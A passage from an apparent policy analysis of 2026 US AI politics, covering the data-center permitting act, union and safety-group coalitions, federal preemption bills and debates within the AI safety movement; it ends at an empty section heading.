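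- It directs regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need.

The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), cited a report by the power consultancy Grid Strategies that found data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that this is roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. Another sponsor, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, promised more than 100,000 jobs, most of them union jobs, in *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). Both senators were trying to pass the bill, so they had reason to choose favourable figures.

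The building trades supported the permitting reform bill. On the day of the House vote, the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers told members in *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) that the bill would mean more power plants and fewer years of waiting. McIntosh (2026), in *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*, lists the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters among the other supporters. The Teamsters' president was campaigning against driverless trucks at the time, but some Teamsters haul materials for construction projects, so the union also stood to gain from the bill.

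The trade unions did not all endorse the Act at once. Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) reported on 7 October that the IBEW had not yet done so, and that it often sides with utilities. The union may have hesitated because of the Act's new federal powers over utility planning. It later endorsed the Act.

The NEA, the West Coast dockworkers and the flight attendants opposed the bill. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) adds National Nurses United and several public employees' unions, which feared for the jobs of federal staff. Johnson's blog campaigned against the bill, but it reproduces the dockworkers' and flight attendants' letters in full.

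Neither letter rejects faster permits in principle. The dockworkers' union (ILWU, 2026) recognised the need for an "efficient and predictable permitting process" but objected to shorter environmental reviews, weaker rights to go to court, and permission to build data centers on public land. Three Democratic senators had offered an amendment to keep data centers off much of that land, but the final text did not include it. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, wanted the next Congress to write a stronger bill with federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment, and negotiations in which local people had a real voice.

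Neither union based its case on AI replacing its own members, though Nelson mentioned voters' distrust of AI companies. Stronger rights for residents and a ban on building on public land might therefore have won over some of the unions that opposed the bill, but they might also have lost the votes of Republicans who wanted fewer restrictions.

Among groups that work on AI, the AI Now Institute opposed the Act. *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called it a "backdoor bailout" of the industry, said it took away the few means states, tribes and local governments had to hold tech companies to account, and dismissed its protections for electricity customers as token. On 13 October, 185 community, labor, climate and environmental justice groups made similar arguments in a joint letter, *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), which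 objected that the bill would weaken states' and tribes' powers under the Clean Water Act.

The Act's main provisions do not cover how companies train or test AI, which is what most AI safety groups want to regulate. The Act could still affect these groups' goals, because more data centers mean more computing power for new models. A group that wants to slow AI development has a reason to oppose such a law, while one that only wants safety tests could reasonably take no position.

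Opponents had some momentum after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that criticised the bill, counted dozens of new data center moratoriums around the country that day, according to Brown's *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers, According to the AI Industry* (2026). Democrats had also won control of the next Congress, which was less likely to pass any version of the bill. The outgoing Congress passed it first, by 62 votes to 33 in the Senate on 19 November and by 249 to 176 in the House on 1 December.

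President Trump signed the permitting bill on 3 December. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, expects lobbying to move to the federal agencies that must implement the law, including over what data centers must pay for grid services. Unions that took opposite sides on the bill, such as those representing electricians and flight attendants, could work together on these charges, since their members all pay electricity bills.

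The labor movement could not realistically have united against the Act, because the building trades would have had to campaign against their own work. Had it done so, it might have stopped the bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so losing three of the senators who supported it would have been enough. In the House, 37 of the 46 Democrats who voted yes would have had to vote no. Union support gave Democrats a good argument for voting yes, though some would surely have done so anyway to support wind and solar power.

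### Which safety demands could unions support?

Unions have already signed broad statements on AI, including the Pro-Human AI Declaration and a worker letter of April 2026. Campaigning for a particular law is a bigger commitment, because a union uses up money and political favours and may have to explain lost work to its members. The likely burden varies a great deal from one demand to another.

| Demand | Workers it would help most | Members who could lose work |
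|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before a company releases a powerful model | Workers who have to rely on it, and the public | Few, unless the tests cause long delays |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | AI company staff | Almost none |
| Human oversight of AI decisions in health care | Nurses, and patients in every union | Almost none |
| A human operator in autonomous trucks | Drivers | Few |
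| A limit on training the most powerful models | Office workers and others whom AI could replace | Building trades, if companies order fewer data centers |
| A national moratorium on data center construction | The same workers, if it slows AI | Building trades, almost immediately |

AI safety groups could propose any of the first three without asking one union to sacrifice anything for another. Human oversight in health care is close to what the AFL-CIO already wants. A safety group could also support the Teamsters on autonomous trucks, but it would need to be honest that if the trucks turn out to cause fewer deaths, a rule that keeps a person on board will protect jobs more than lives.

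The effect of a limit on training is harder to judge. Data centers also run existing models for customers, so a company that had to stop training a stronger model would not necessarily cancel a building. It might need more capacity if demand for its current models kept rising. But investors are paying for computers to train future models, and the trades would be right to expect some cancellations if a government limited that training for long.

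Safety groups could try to make up for the lost work. Transmission lines and power plants employ many of the same people as data centers, which is partly why the permitting act appeals to the trades. A coalition could offer to support that construction if the trades support training limits. But climate groups would have to accept the gas plants, or the Boilermakers would have to do without them, and either could refuse.

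Leaving a construction moratorium out of the joint demand would be simpler. Under an opt-in arrangement, the electricians could sign a call for safety tests while nurses and office workers pursued a moratorium under their own names. The electricians would still oppose their partners on the moratorium, so both sides would have to agree in advance not to let that dispute end their work on testing.

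## Broad AI coalitions and the fight over US federal law

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute have already signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside AI safety groups. The Future of Life Institute published it on 4 March 2026, with support from Christian leaders, Trump supporters and progressive campaigners.

### The meeting in New Orleans

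The declaration took its final form at a New Orleans hotel in January. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an extract from a report in The Verge, describes about 90 guests who did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Conservative academics sat next to union representatives, and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president met right-wing commentators. The secrecy probably helped, because nobody could refuse to come because of another guest and nobody's supporters could object in advance.

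In the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) says that participants wrote the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. In 2023, by contrast, most people first saw the institute's pause letter as a finished text. Writing a text together gives participants a reason to defend it later, but each can also ask for an addition.

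The individual signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others included the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By May the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed well over 200 organisations. The number is a poor measure of strength, because several organisations appear twice and the list includes a photography business and a tutoring company.

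Some important organisations did not sign the declaration. The best-known AI ethics groups were missing, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. The Teamsters, the building trades unions and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) did not sign either. The AFL-CIO took part only through its Tech Institute, which was a weaker commitment than signing as a federation. The signature list does not show whether the absent groups refused or were never invited.

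### What the principles would require

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, family and childhood, personal liberty, and companies' responsibility. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles.

Roughly half of the principles would require actions that a court could check. Companies would have to label AI content that people could mistake for human work, test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and make sure operators could promptly shut down a powerful system. Executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited products aimed at children. Adopting these principles would require a government to act, though it would still have to settle details such as which test results should stop a release.

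The other half leave much more room for interpretation, and on these points the signatories form a conflationary alliance. The declaration calls for the prosperity AI creates to be "shared broadly", which a union can read as higher wages and an investor as economic growth. It also states that AI must not curtail freedom of speech, which may make a conservative broadcaster think of social media companies removing posts and a civil liberties group think of police surveillance at protests.

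Even the stronger principles commit signatories to little, because signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the list. The actors' union could sign because of the principles on deceptive AI identities without promising to campaign for a ban on superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a written reservation that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". An organisation has little reason to qualify its support for a vague principle, but liability is one of the subjects on which the declaration is most specific.

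Public support for the principles follows a similar pattern. In polling that Hardin cites, 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, so this is weak evidence of support for any law. A more informative poll, on the declaration's website, found that 69 percent of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe.

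Humans First signed the principles but did not stay bipartisan. Its March meeting in New York included a colleague of Bannon's and a former organiser of the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that a month later the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" in favour of an "America First AI policy". Conservatives may listen more readily to such a group than to a mixed one, so the change could still help the cause. But it suggests that people from opposite parties find it easier to sign a text together than to run a group together.

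### One demand instead of 33

Five months earlier, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement with a single demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that companies would develop superintelligence safely and controllably. The institute counts 134,015 signatures. The demand is narrow but very strong, since it would stop the work that several of the world's most valuable companies describe as their goal.

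Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed both texts, so a strong demand did not drive away the most politically varied signatories, at least among well-known individuals. Organisations have more to consider. A union's leaders, for example, must answer to members who may work in AI or build data centers. The declaration gave organisations other reasons to join, much as adding issues kept every member in the earlier example of a coalition on AI testing.

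The declaration also includes the superintelligence ban, but with slightly different wording. The 2025 statement requires a consensus that development "will be done" safely, while the declaration requires only that it "can be done" safely. The change may be an accident of drafting, but it would matter a great deal in a law, because a company could meet the weaker test by showing that a safe method exists, without showing that anybody would use it.

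Neither text defines superintelligence or specifies who decides when scientists have reached a consensus. But a legislator who has read the 2025 statement knows what its supporters want. The declaration doesn't rank its principles, and if its signatories split the 60 meetings with legislators from the earlier example evenly among them, each principle would get fewer than two. The declaration is more useful for helping groups meet and find out where they agree. They would then need to choose a few demands to pursue, and the US Congress made that choice urgent in 2026.

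### The 2025 attempts to block state laws

States had passed most American AI laws, and many AI companies wanted Congress to override them. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, but some of the strongest opposition came from fellow Republicans, including Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson (Texas Tribune, 2025).

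Cruz offered one member of the opposition, Blackburn, a separate compromise. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, which matter to musicians in her state, Tennessee. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reports that the amended ban had momentum until Blackburn backed out and joined Democrats to remove it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes her explanation that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

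The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Campaigners often cite this vote, but it exaggerates how much senators agreed. A few hours earlier, the ban's fate had depended on one senator's view of a compromise. Once that deal collapsed, Cruz voted with the majority too.

A second attempt followed in late 2025, when Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. In Shuler (2025), the AFL-CIO's president urged members of Congress to oppose "any federal preemption provisions". Unions also signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Labor Letter Oppose AI Preemption in the NDAA* (2025), which warned that states would lose the power to deal with worker surveillance, biased algorithms and job losses.

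*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that "safety-focused" donors fund Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and that it was a leading group on one side of a $150 million lobbying fight. Because ARI is not a labor organisation, its decision to publish the unions' letter is better evidence of cooperation between the labor and AI safety movements than separate letters with the same demand would have been. Republicans dropped the block on state AI laws from the bill. President Trump then issued an executive order against such laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that this proposal would let states keep general laws against fraud and harm to children but stop them from regulating how companies develop AI.

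### The Great American AI Act

Both 2025 attempts would have taken away state laws and put almost nothing in their place. The next proposal, the Great American AI Act, offered something in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that a safety group immediately called it too weak.

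Its main safety provisions would apply to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue:

- They would publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and a safety report before releasing a new model.
- They would report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that would get $100 million a year.
- Independent auditors with a licence from CAISI would check their work.
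- They would pay $1 million for each violation.

In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for the most advanced AI. Bullock, who works on AI safety at the Institute for Law & AI, compares it with a new Illinois law under which AI companies hire and pay their own auditors. Those auditors will want to be easy on their customers, and the state can do little to stop them. The federal draft would let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licences and write rules on conflicts of interest. It would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety plans. California cannot set such a minimum, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, complied with the state's law by publishing a cursory, general plan.

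Bullock nevertheless thought Congress should reject the draft as written, mainly because it might override so many state laws. The draft covers training and testing before release, and courts tend to weigh what a law does more than how legislators describe it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and the Supreme Court treated the ban as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to make. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children could be overridden if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

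The uncertainty gave many groups a reason to oppose the draft. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data. Bullock thought it would almost certainly override laws in Texas and Colorado too, and perhaps the child safety laws. A parents' group, a union and a civil rights organisation could each fear losing a law it had helped to pass.

Opposition also came from people who agreed on little else. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collected several reactions:

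- Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no" as a giveaway to the industry.
- The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".
- NetChoice, an industry group, complained that the audits might expose trade secrets.
- Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".
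- The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, wanted the audits but thought states should continue to lead.

### Why stopping a bill takes less agreement

People can oppose a bill together for different reasons, because each of them only has to prefer current law. Those who write a bill have to find a text that every necessary supporter prefers to current law, then defend it through both chambers of Congress and get it past the president.

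Suppose four groups score two features of the June draft, its audits and its override of state laws. A positive score means the group prefers that feature to current law. The "narrow" version would override only state laws on catastrophic risk and replace them with the federal audits.

| Group | Audits | Broad override | Total for broad bill | Narrow override | Total for narrow bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
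| AI safety group | +4 | −5 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Child safety group | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Union | +1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Industry association | −3 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The safety group, the child safety group, the union and the industry association all oppose the broad bill, although the safety group likes the audits that the industry association wants to remove. They can oppose it without meeting or agreeing on a replacement. The safety group supports the narrow bill, the child safety group has no reason to take a side, and only the union and the industry association still object.

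The scores are invented, but Bullock made much the same prediction about real groups. Bullock expected child safety advocates and most of the AI safety community to support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. So a coalition that has defeated preemption several times may be less united than it appears, because nobody has yet offered its members a narrow version.

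The three civil society groups in the table could agree on a bill of their own. A bill with audits and no override would score 4, 0 and 1 for them, so none would be worse off. But the industry association would oppose it, and so would the Republicans who wanted preemption.

Blocking a bill also leaves current law in place, and current law has its own problems. On 12 June, shortly after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model. Bullock points out that officials had to improvise with powers Congress had not designed for AI, and that the company had no regular procedure for challenging the decision. The state laws that campaigners defended were also fairly modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while those close to existing industry practice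 became law.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Cruz worked on a different bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Over the summer Cruz had planned a committee vote on several AI bills, but Blackburn wanted a larger package with rules on children's safety and copyright, and IAPP described the result as a stalemate. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the three senators' bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic had just alarmed some members of Congress by saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

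Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises Reuters reporting based on interviews with Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text, so it was unclear how many. They were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

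The power to block a release went further than anything in the June draft. A group mainly worried about catastrophe might have found that power worth the loss of some state laws. A civil rights organisation had much less to gain, because a discriminatory hiring system is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk.

### The letter of 16 September

Twenty organisations wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, five days after Reuters published its report. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they make three strong and fairly narrow demands, which they call "the minimum threshold" for a federal law.

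| Demand in the letter | June draft of the Great American AI Act | Senate bill as described in September |
|---|---|---|
| The government sets binding safety standards | Partly. Officials could write detailed rules, but it is unclear what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate | Largely. Companies would have a duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block models |
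| Independent audits are mandatory | Yes | Undecided, because senators disagreed about who would run the tests |
| States can pass stricter laws | No, for three years, on AI development | No |

The signatories named a minimum, which supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons failed to do in Geneva two months later. A minimum is useful only if its supporters refuse anything lower. The signatories did not say in the letter what they would do about a bill that met only two of their demands, and the Senate bill could easily have become such a bill.

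Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI signed the letter alongside Consumer Reports, the democracy group Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter says that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Such language had divided AI's critics in 2023, but three years later consumer and democracy groups were willing to sign a letter that used it. They could do so partly because the letter made demands of companies, so nobody could reasonably claim that it protected the industry.

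But no union or leading AI ethics group signed. The letter hardly mentions work. It leaves out surveillance by employers and lists whistleblower protection among measures that merely "deserve Congress's attention". Unions had no obvious reason to object to its demands, since the AFT and the flight attendants had attacked the June draft for overriding state laws. The letter does not discuss construction, so their disagreements over data centers would not have been an obstacle. They may have had other priorities, or ARI may have had too little time to recruit them.

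### Three coalitions and their overlap

Two other broad coalitions had addressed federal AI policy. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and labor, environmental, racial justice and consumer groups announced the People's AI Action Plan in response to the Trump administration's own plan. On 28 April 2026 (Consumer Federation of America, 2026), 40 organisations sent Congress a letter about workers. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) includes the full text and lists 42 signatories, two of which joined after delivery.

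The names on the lists overlap as follows:

| Documents | Organisations on both lists | Share of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Senate letter and worker letter | 4 | 20% |
| Senate letter and People's AI Action Plan | 3 | 15% |
| Worker letter and People's AI Action Plan | 14 | 33% |

Four groups signed both letters: ARI, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project appear on both the Senate letter and the People's AI Action Plan. Two more signatories of the Senate letter, Demand Progress Action and Economic Security Project Action, have sister organisations on the plan, which would raise the overlap from three to five if counted. The comparison uses the 88 names AI Now published at the launch. The plan later grew to more than 130 groups, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025),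 so the true overlap could be larger.

Labor groups and AI ethics groups shared more members with each other than either did with the coalition led by safety groups. The lists reflect whom the organisers knew and asked, as well as who agreed with the text, so a small overlap probably also means weak ties between the groups.

Public Citizen is the only organisation on all three lists, and it also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It is an obvious candidate to connect the movements concerned with present harms and existential risk, because its staff have criticised AI companies over the first and signed a warning about the second. Relying on one organisation is risky, though. If Public Citizen lost interest or became unacceptable to one side, no other group would connect all three coalitions.

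By May, the declaration also had the support of 8 of the 20 groups that later signed the Senate letter, 7 of the 42 on the worker letter, and 10 of the 88 on the plan. Most of these groups probably knew one another already, so it is hard to tell whether the New Orleans meeting made their later cooperation easier.

The documents' demands have less in common. The text launching the People's AI Action Plan calls for "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all" and leaves concrete proposals to each member. This let climate groups, nurses and immigration lawyers oppose the same government plan, but it gave Congress no joint demand. The worker letter calls on Congress to "center" workers in any federal law, which could mean almost anything, but it also sets a clear condition that the law must be "a floor, not a ceiling" for the states.

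That condition is the only specific demand the two letters share. It is also the easiest for the groups to agree on, because it lets each pursue its own subject in the states. A union can seek limits on workplace surveillance in California while a safety group works on audits in Illinois, and neither needs the other's approval.

Safety groups were more willing to support labor's text than unions were to support the safety groups' texts. ARI and Encode signed the worker letter before it went to Congress, and the Future of Life Institute signed afterwards. Unions had signed the institute's broad, loosely worded declaration, but not the Senate letter, whose few demands could have shaped a law.

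### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, signed the Senate letter shortly after making an agreement with OpenAI. The two had been backing separate California ballot measures on AI and children, and in January 2026 they agreed to support a joint one.

Common Sense Media had good reasons to agree. Two similar measures on one ballot can confuse voters into rejecting both, and campaigning against a company as rich as OpenAI would have been expensive. But a measure that OpenAI helped write was unlikely to require more than OpenAI would accept. An ally that wanted stricter rules then had to support the weaker text, stay silent, or publicly oppose a respected children's group.

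Common Sense Media still worked with other critics of the industry after the agreement. Eight months later, it and 19 other organisations signed the Senate letter, telling senators that AI companies could not be trusted to set the rules for public safety. An organisation can apparently negotiate with a company on one subject and demand binding law on another, as long as its partners believe it would refuse a deal on the subject they work on together.

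### After the midterm elections

The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, had raised concerns. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The committee could vote only in the short session after the November elections. In that session Congress passed the permitting law that made data centers easier to build, but by early December it had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI.

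After the Democrats' victory in November, AI became an issue in the contest to lead the party in the Senate. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They want the new majority to hold its hearings in public, unlike the private meetings Schumer organised for senators in 2023.

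Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, for a plan on their first day as leader. His letter proposes outside evaluation of AI models, rules to hold companies accountable and a special Senate committee on AI. It also suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) describes Van Hollen's reply, which includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen thus both support something close to the audits that the September letter demands, but Hickenlooper's letter does not mention state laws.

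Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, and then President Trump's signature. Trump has pressed Congress to override state AI laws since 2025, so preemption will probably return as a condition of any federal safety law. The groups that united against broad preemption would then have to decide whether to accept a narrow form of it.

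## Disagreements among AI safety advocates

AI safety groups would struggle to agree on a narrow form of preemption, because they disagree about how much a federal law should demand of AI companies. Some advocates want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI that would far exceed people at almost every mental task. Others would let development continue, but more slowly and under rules that governments enforce. Still others think powerful AI is coming anyway, so people who take the danger seriously should join the leading companies and build it carefully.

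### Stop, slow down or build carefully

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, divides the safety community into two camps. One thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, and concludes that its own company or country should build it first. The other thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark argues that the 2023 extinction statement hid this division because both camps signed it, and that the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence exposed it. He invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 call, and none did.

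Tegmark also thinks the camps want different policies. Those who would race tend to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while their opponents want binding standards like those for medicines, which a company cannot sell until independent experts approve them.

Many people fit neither description. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. In an informal online poll of 39 people interested in the movement, 13 percent said nobody should ever build AI as capable as humans, 26 percent wanted a pause now, and 21 percent wanted one if AI reached some threshold. Another 31 percent preferred other regulation, and only 5 percent wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory. Someone who would pause at a threshold belongs clearly to neither camp until AI reaches it. However, the people who answer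 online polls do not control the movement's money, and one critic thought most of it supported racing.

Each of the two camps also combines a prediction with a policy, but an engineer can believe that superintelligence is inevitable, work for a leading company, and still want government regulation. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies used the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

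The legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the plan combines government rules with continued work at the leading companies.

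For someone who wants a ban, a wait of 60 to 90 days does not solve the main problem, because companies would go on building superintelligence afterwards. Some campaigners distrusted the companies well before these calls. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, complained in 2025 that some safety advocates saw certain AI companies as "good guys". De Simone thought all the leading companies were in the same dangerous race.

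The campaign for a ban continued after the calls for pacing. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself. A month later, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described advocates as still clashing over whether to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

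The two sides could work together on parts of Amodei's plan. Supporters of a ban and supporters of pacing could both back a law that lets the government block training runs, although ban supporters hope it would block every run and pacing supporters only an occasional one. They could leave that disagreement until the law exists. They would find it harder to agree on a bill that explicitly allowed training to resume after 90 days, since ban supporters would be endorsing what they want to prevent.

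### The argument over a mass movement

Safety advocates also disagree about tactics. Most used to rely on insider tactics, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes them working in AI companies, government and think tanks. In 2025, more tried to reach the public. One campaigner went on a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

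That September, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. Leicht starts from the claim that which policies are useful keeps changing. Whether a rule works may depend on how competitive Chinese models are, or on how much computing power companies use to train and to run models. In Leicht's view, if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its demand would already have become unworkable.

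This is a good argument against organising around technical thresholds. It is weaker against demands about procedure, because independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and states' freedom to pass their own laws would remain useful even if companies changed how they trained their models.

Leicht also argues that a movement cannot change its demands as easily as a small group of experts can, because members may see a new demand as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with many different complaints, but its supporters could not easily have moved together to another issue. Leicht thought AI safety had no demand that ambitious, only modest ones such as transparency, which do not inspire many people. The Future of Life Institute made a more ambitious one the next month when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Campaigns can survive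 a change of demand, as Stop Killer Robots did, but a small steering committee ran that campaign, and a mass movement might not accept being run that way.

Progress on AI safety is also hard to see because nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits when the figures justify it. Members of an AI safety coalition may therefore celebrate visible changes whether or not they reduce the risk. Leicht gives the example of a company that stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally, which may look like a victory but could make matters worse.

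Leicht expects allies to take over such a movement. Few people will join because of a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so organisers have to recruit people who are worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those causes are more popular, and legislators could satisfy their supporters with a law that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

The 2026 midterm elections give this prediction some support. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Congress, meanwhile, had still passed no law on the safety of advanced AI. But residents had their own reasons to oppose data centers, so these votes are not evidence that anyone had captured a safety movement.

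PauseAI US tries to prevent a takeover by settling its demand first. De Simone says people may join for any reason as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions, which is roughly how the founders of Stop Killer Robots recruited. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, thinks an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would still fail because people who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm it, and points to disputes over how much water data centers use. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report for the research group Social Change Lab, replies that experts underestimate how well the public can understand complex topics.

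Advocates of organising also argue that experts' access to policymakers now achieves less than it did. Insiders helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, but President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered only the largest and most expensive models. It would have required safety plans, annual audits and protection for whistleblowers. Advocates of organising conclude that being moderate gains little if companies fight even a bill this moderate, and that legislators will act only when voters push them.

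Insider work has a better record than this suggests. Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* notes that in 2025 Newsom signed a different AI safety bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who proposed SB 1047.

Leicht agrees that legislators respond to voters, and credits public opinion with helping to defeat the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. Leicht thinks public opinion had this effect because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had organised it, supporters of the block could have dismissed it, and officials might have started to dismiss spontaneous support too. The disagreement is therefore about whether paid organising strengthens public support or discredits it. Leicht prefers a variety of narrow groups, such as the youth organisation Encode, that each represent a particular constituency.

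Radical protesters could also damage the experts' reputation. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly separate, which is difficult when the same donors may fund both. Rogers thinks radicals can either help or hurt moderates. Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking roads, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes.

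### What "AI safety" means

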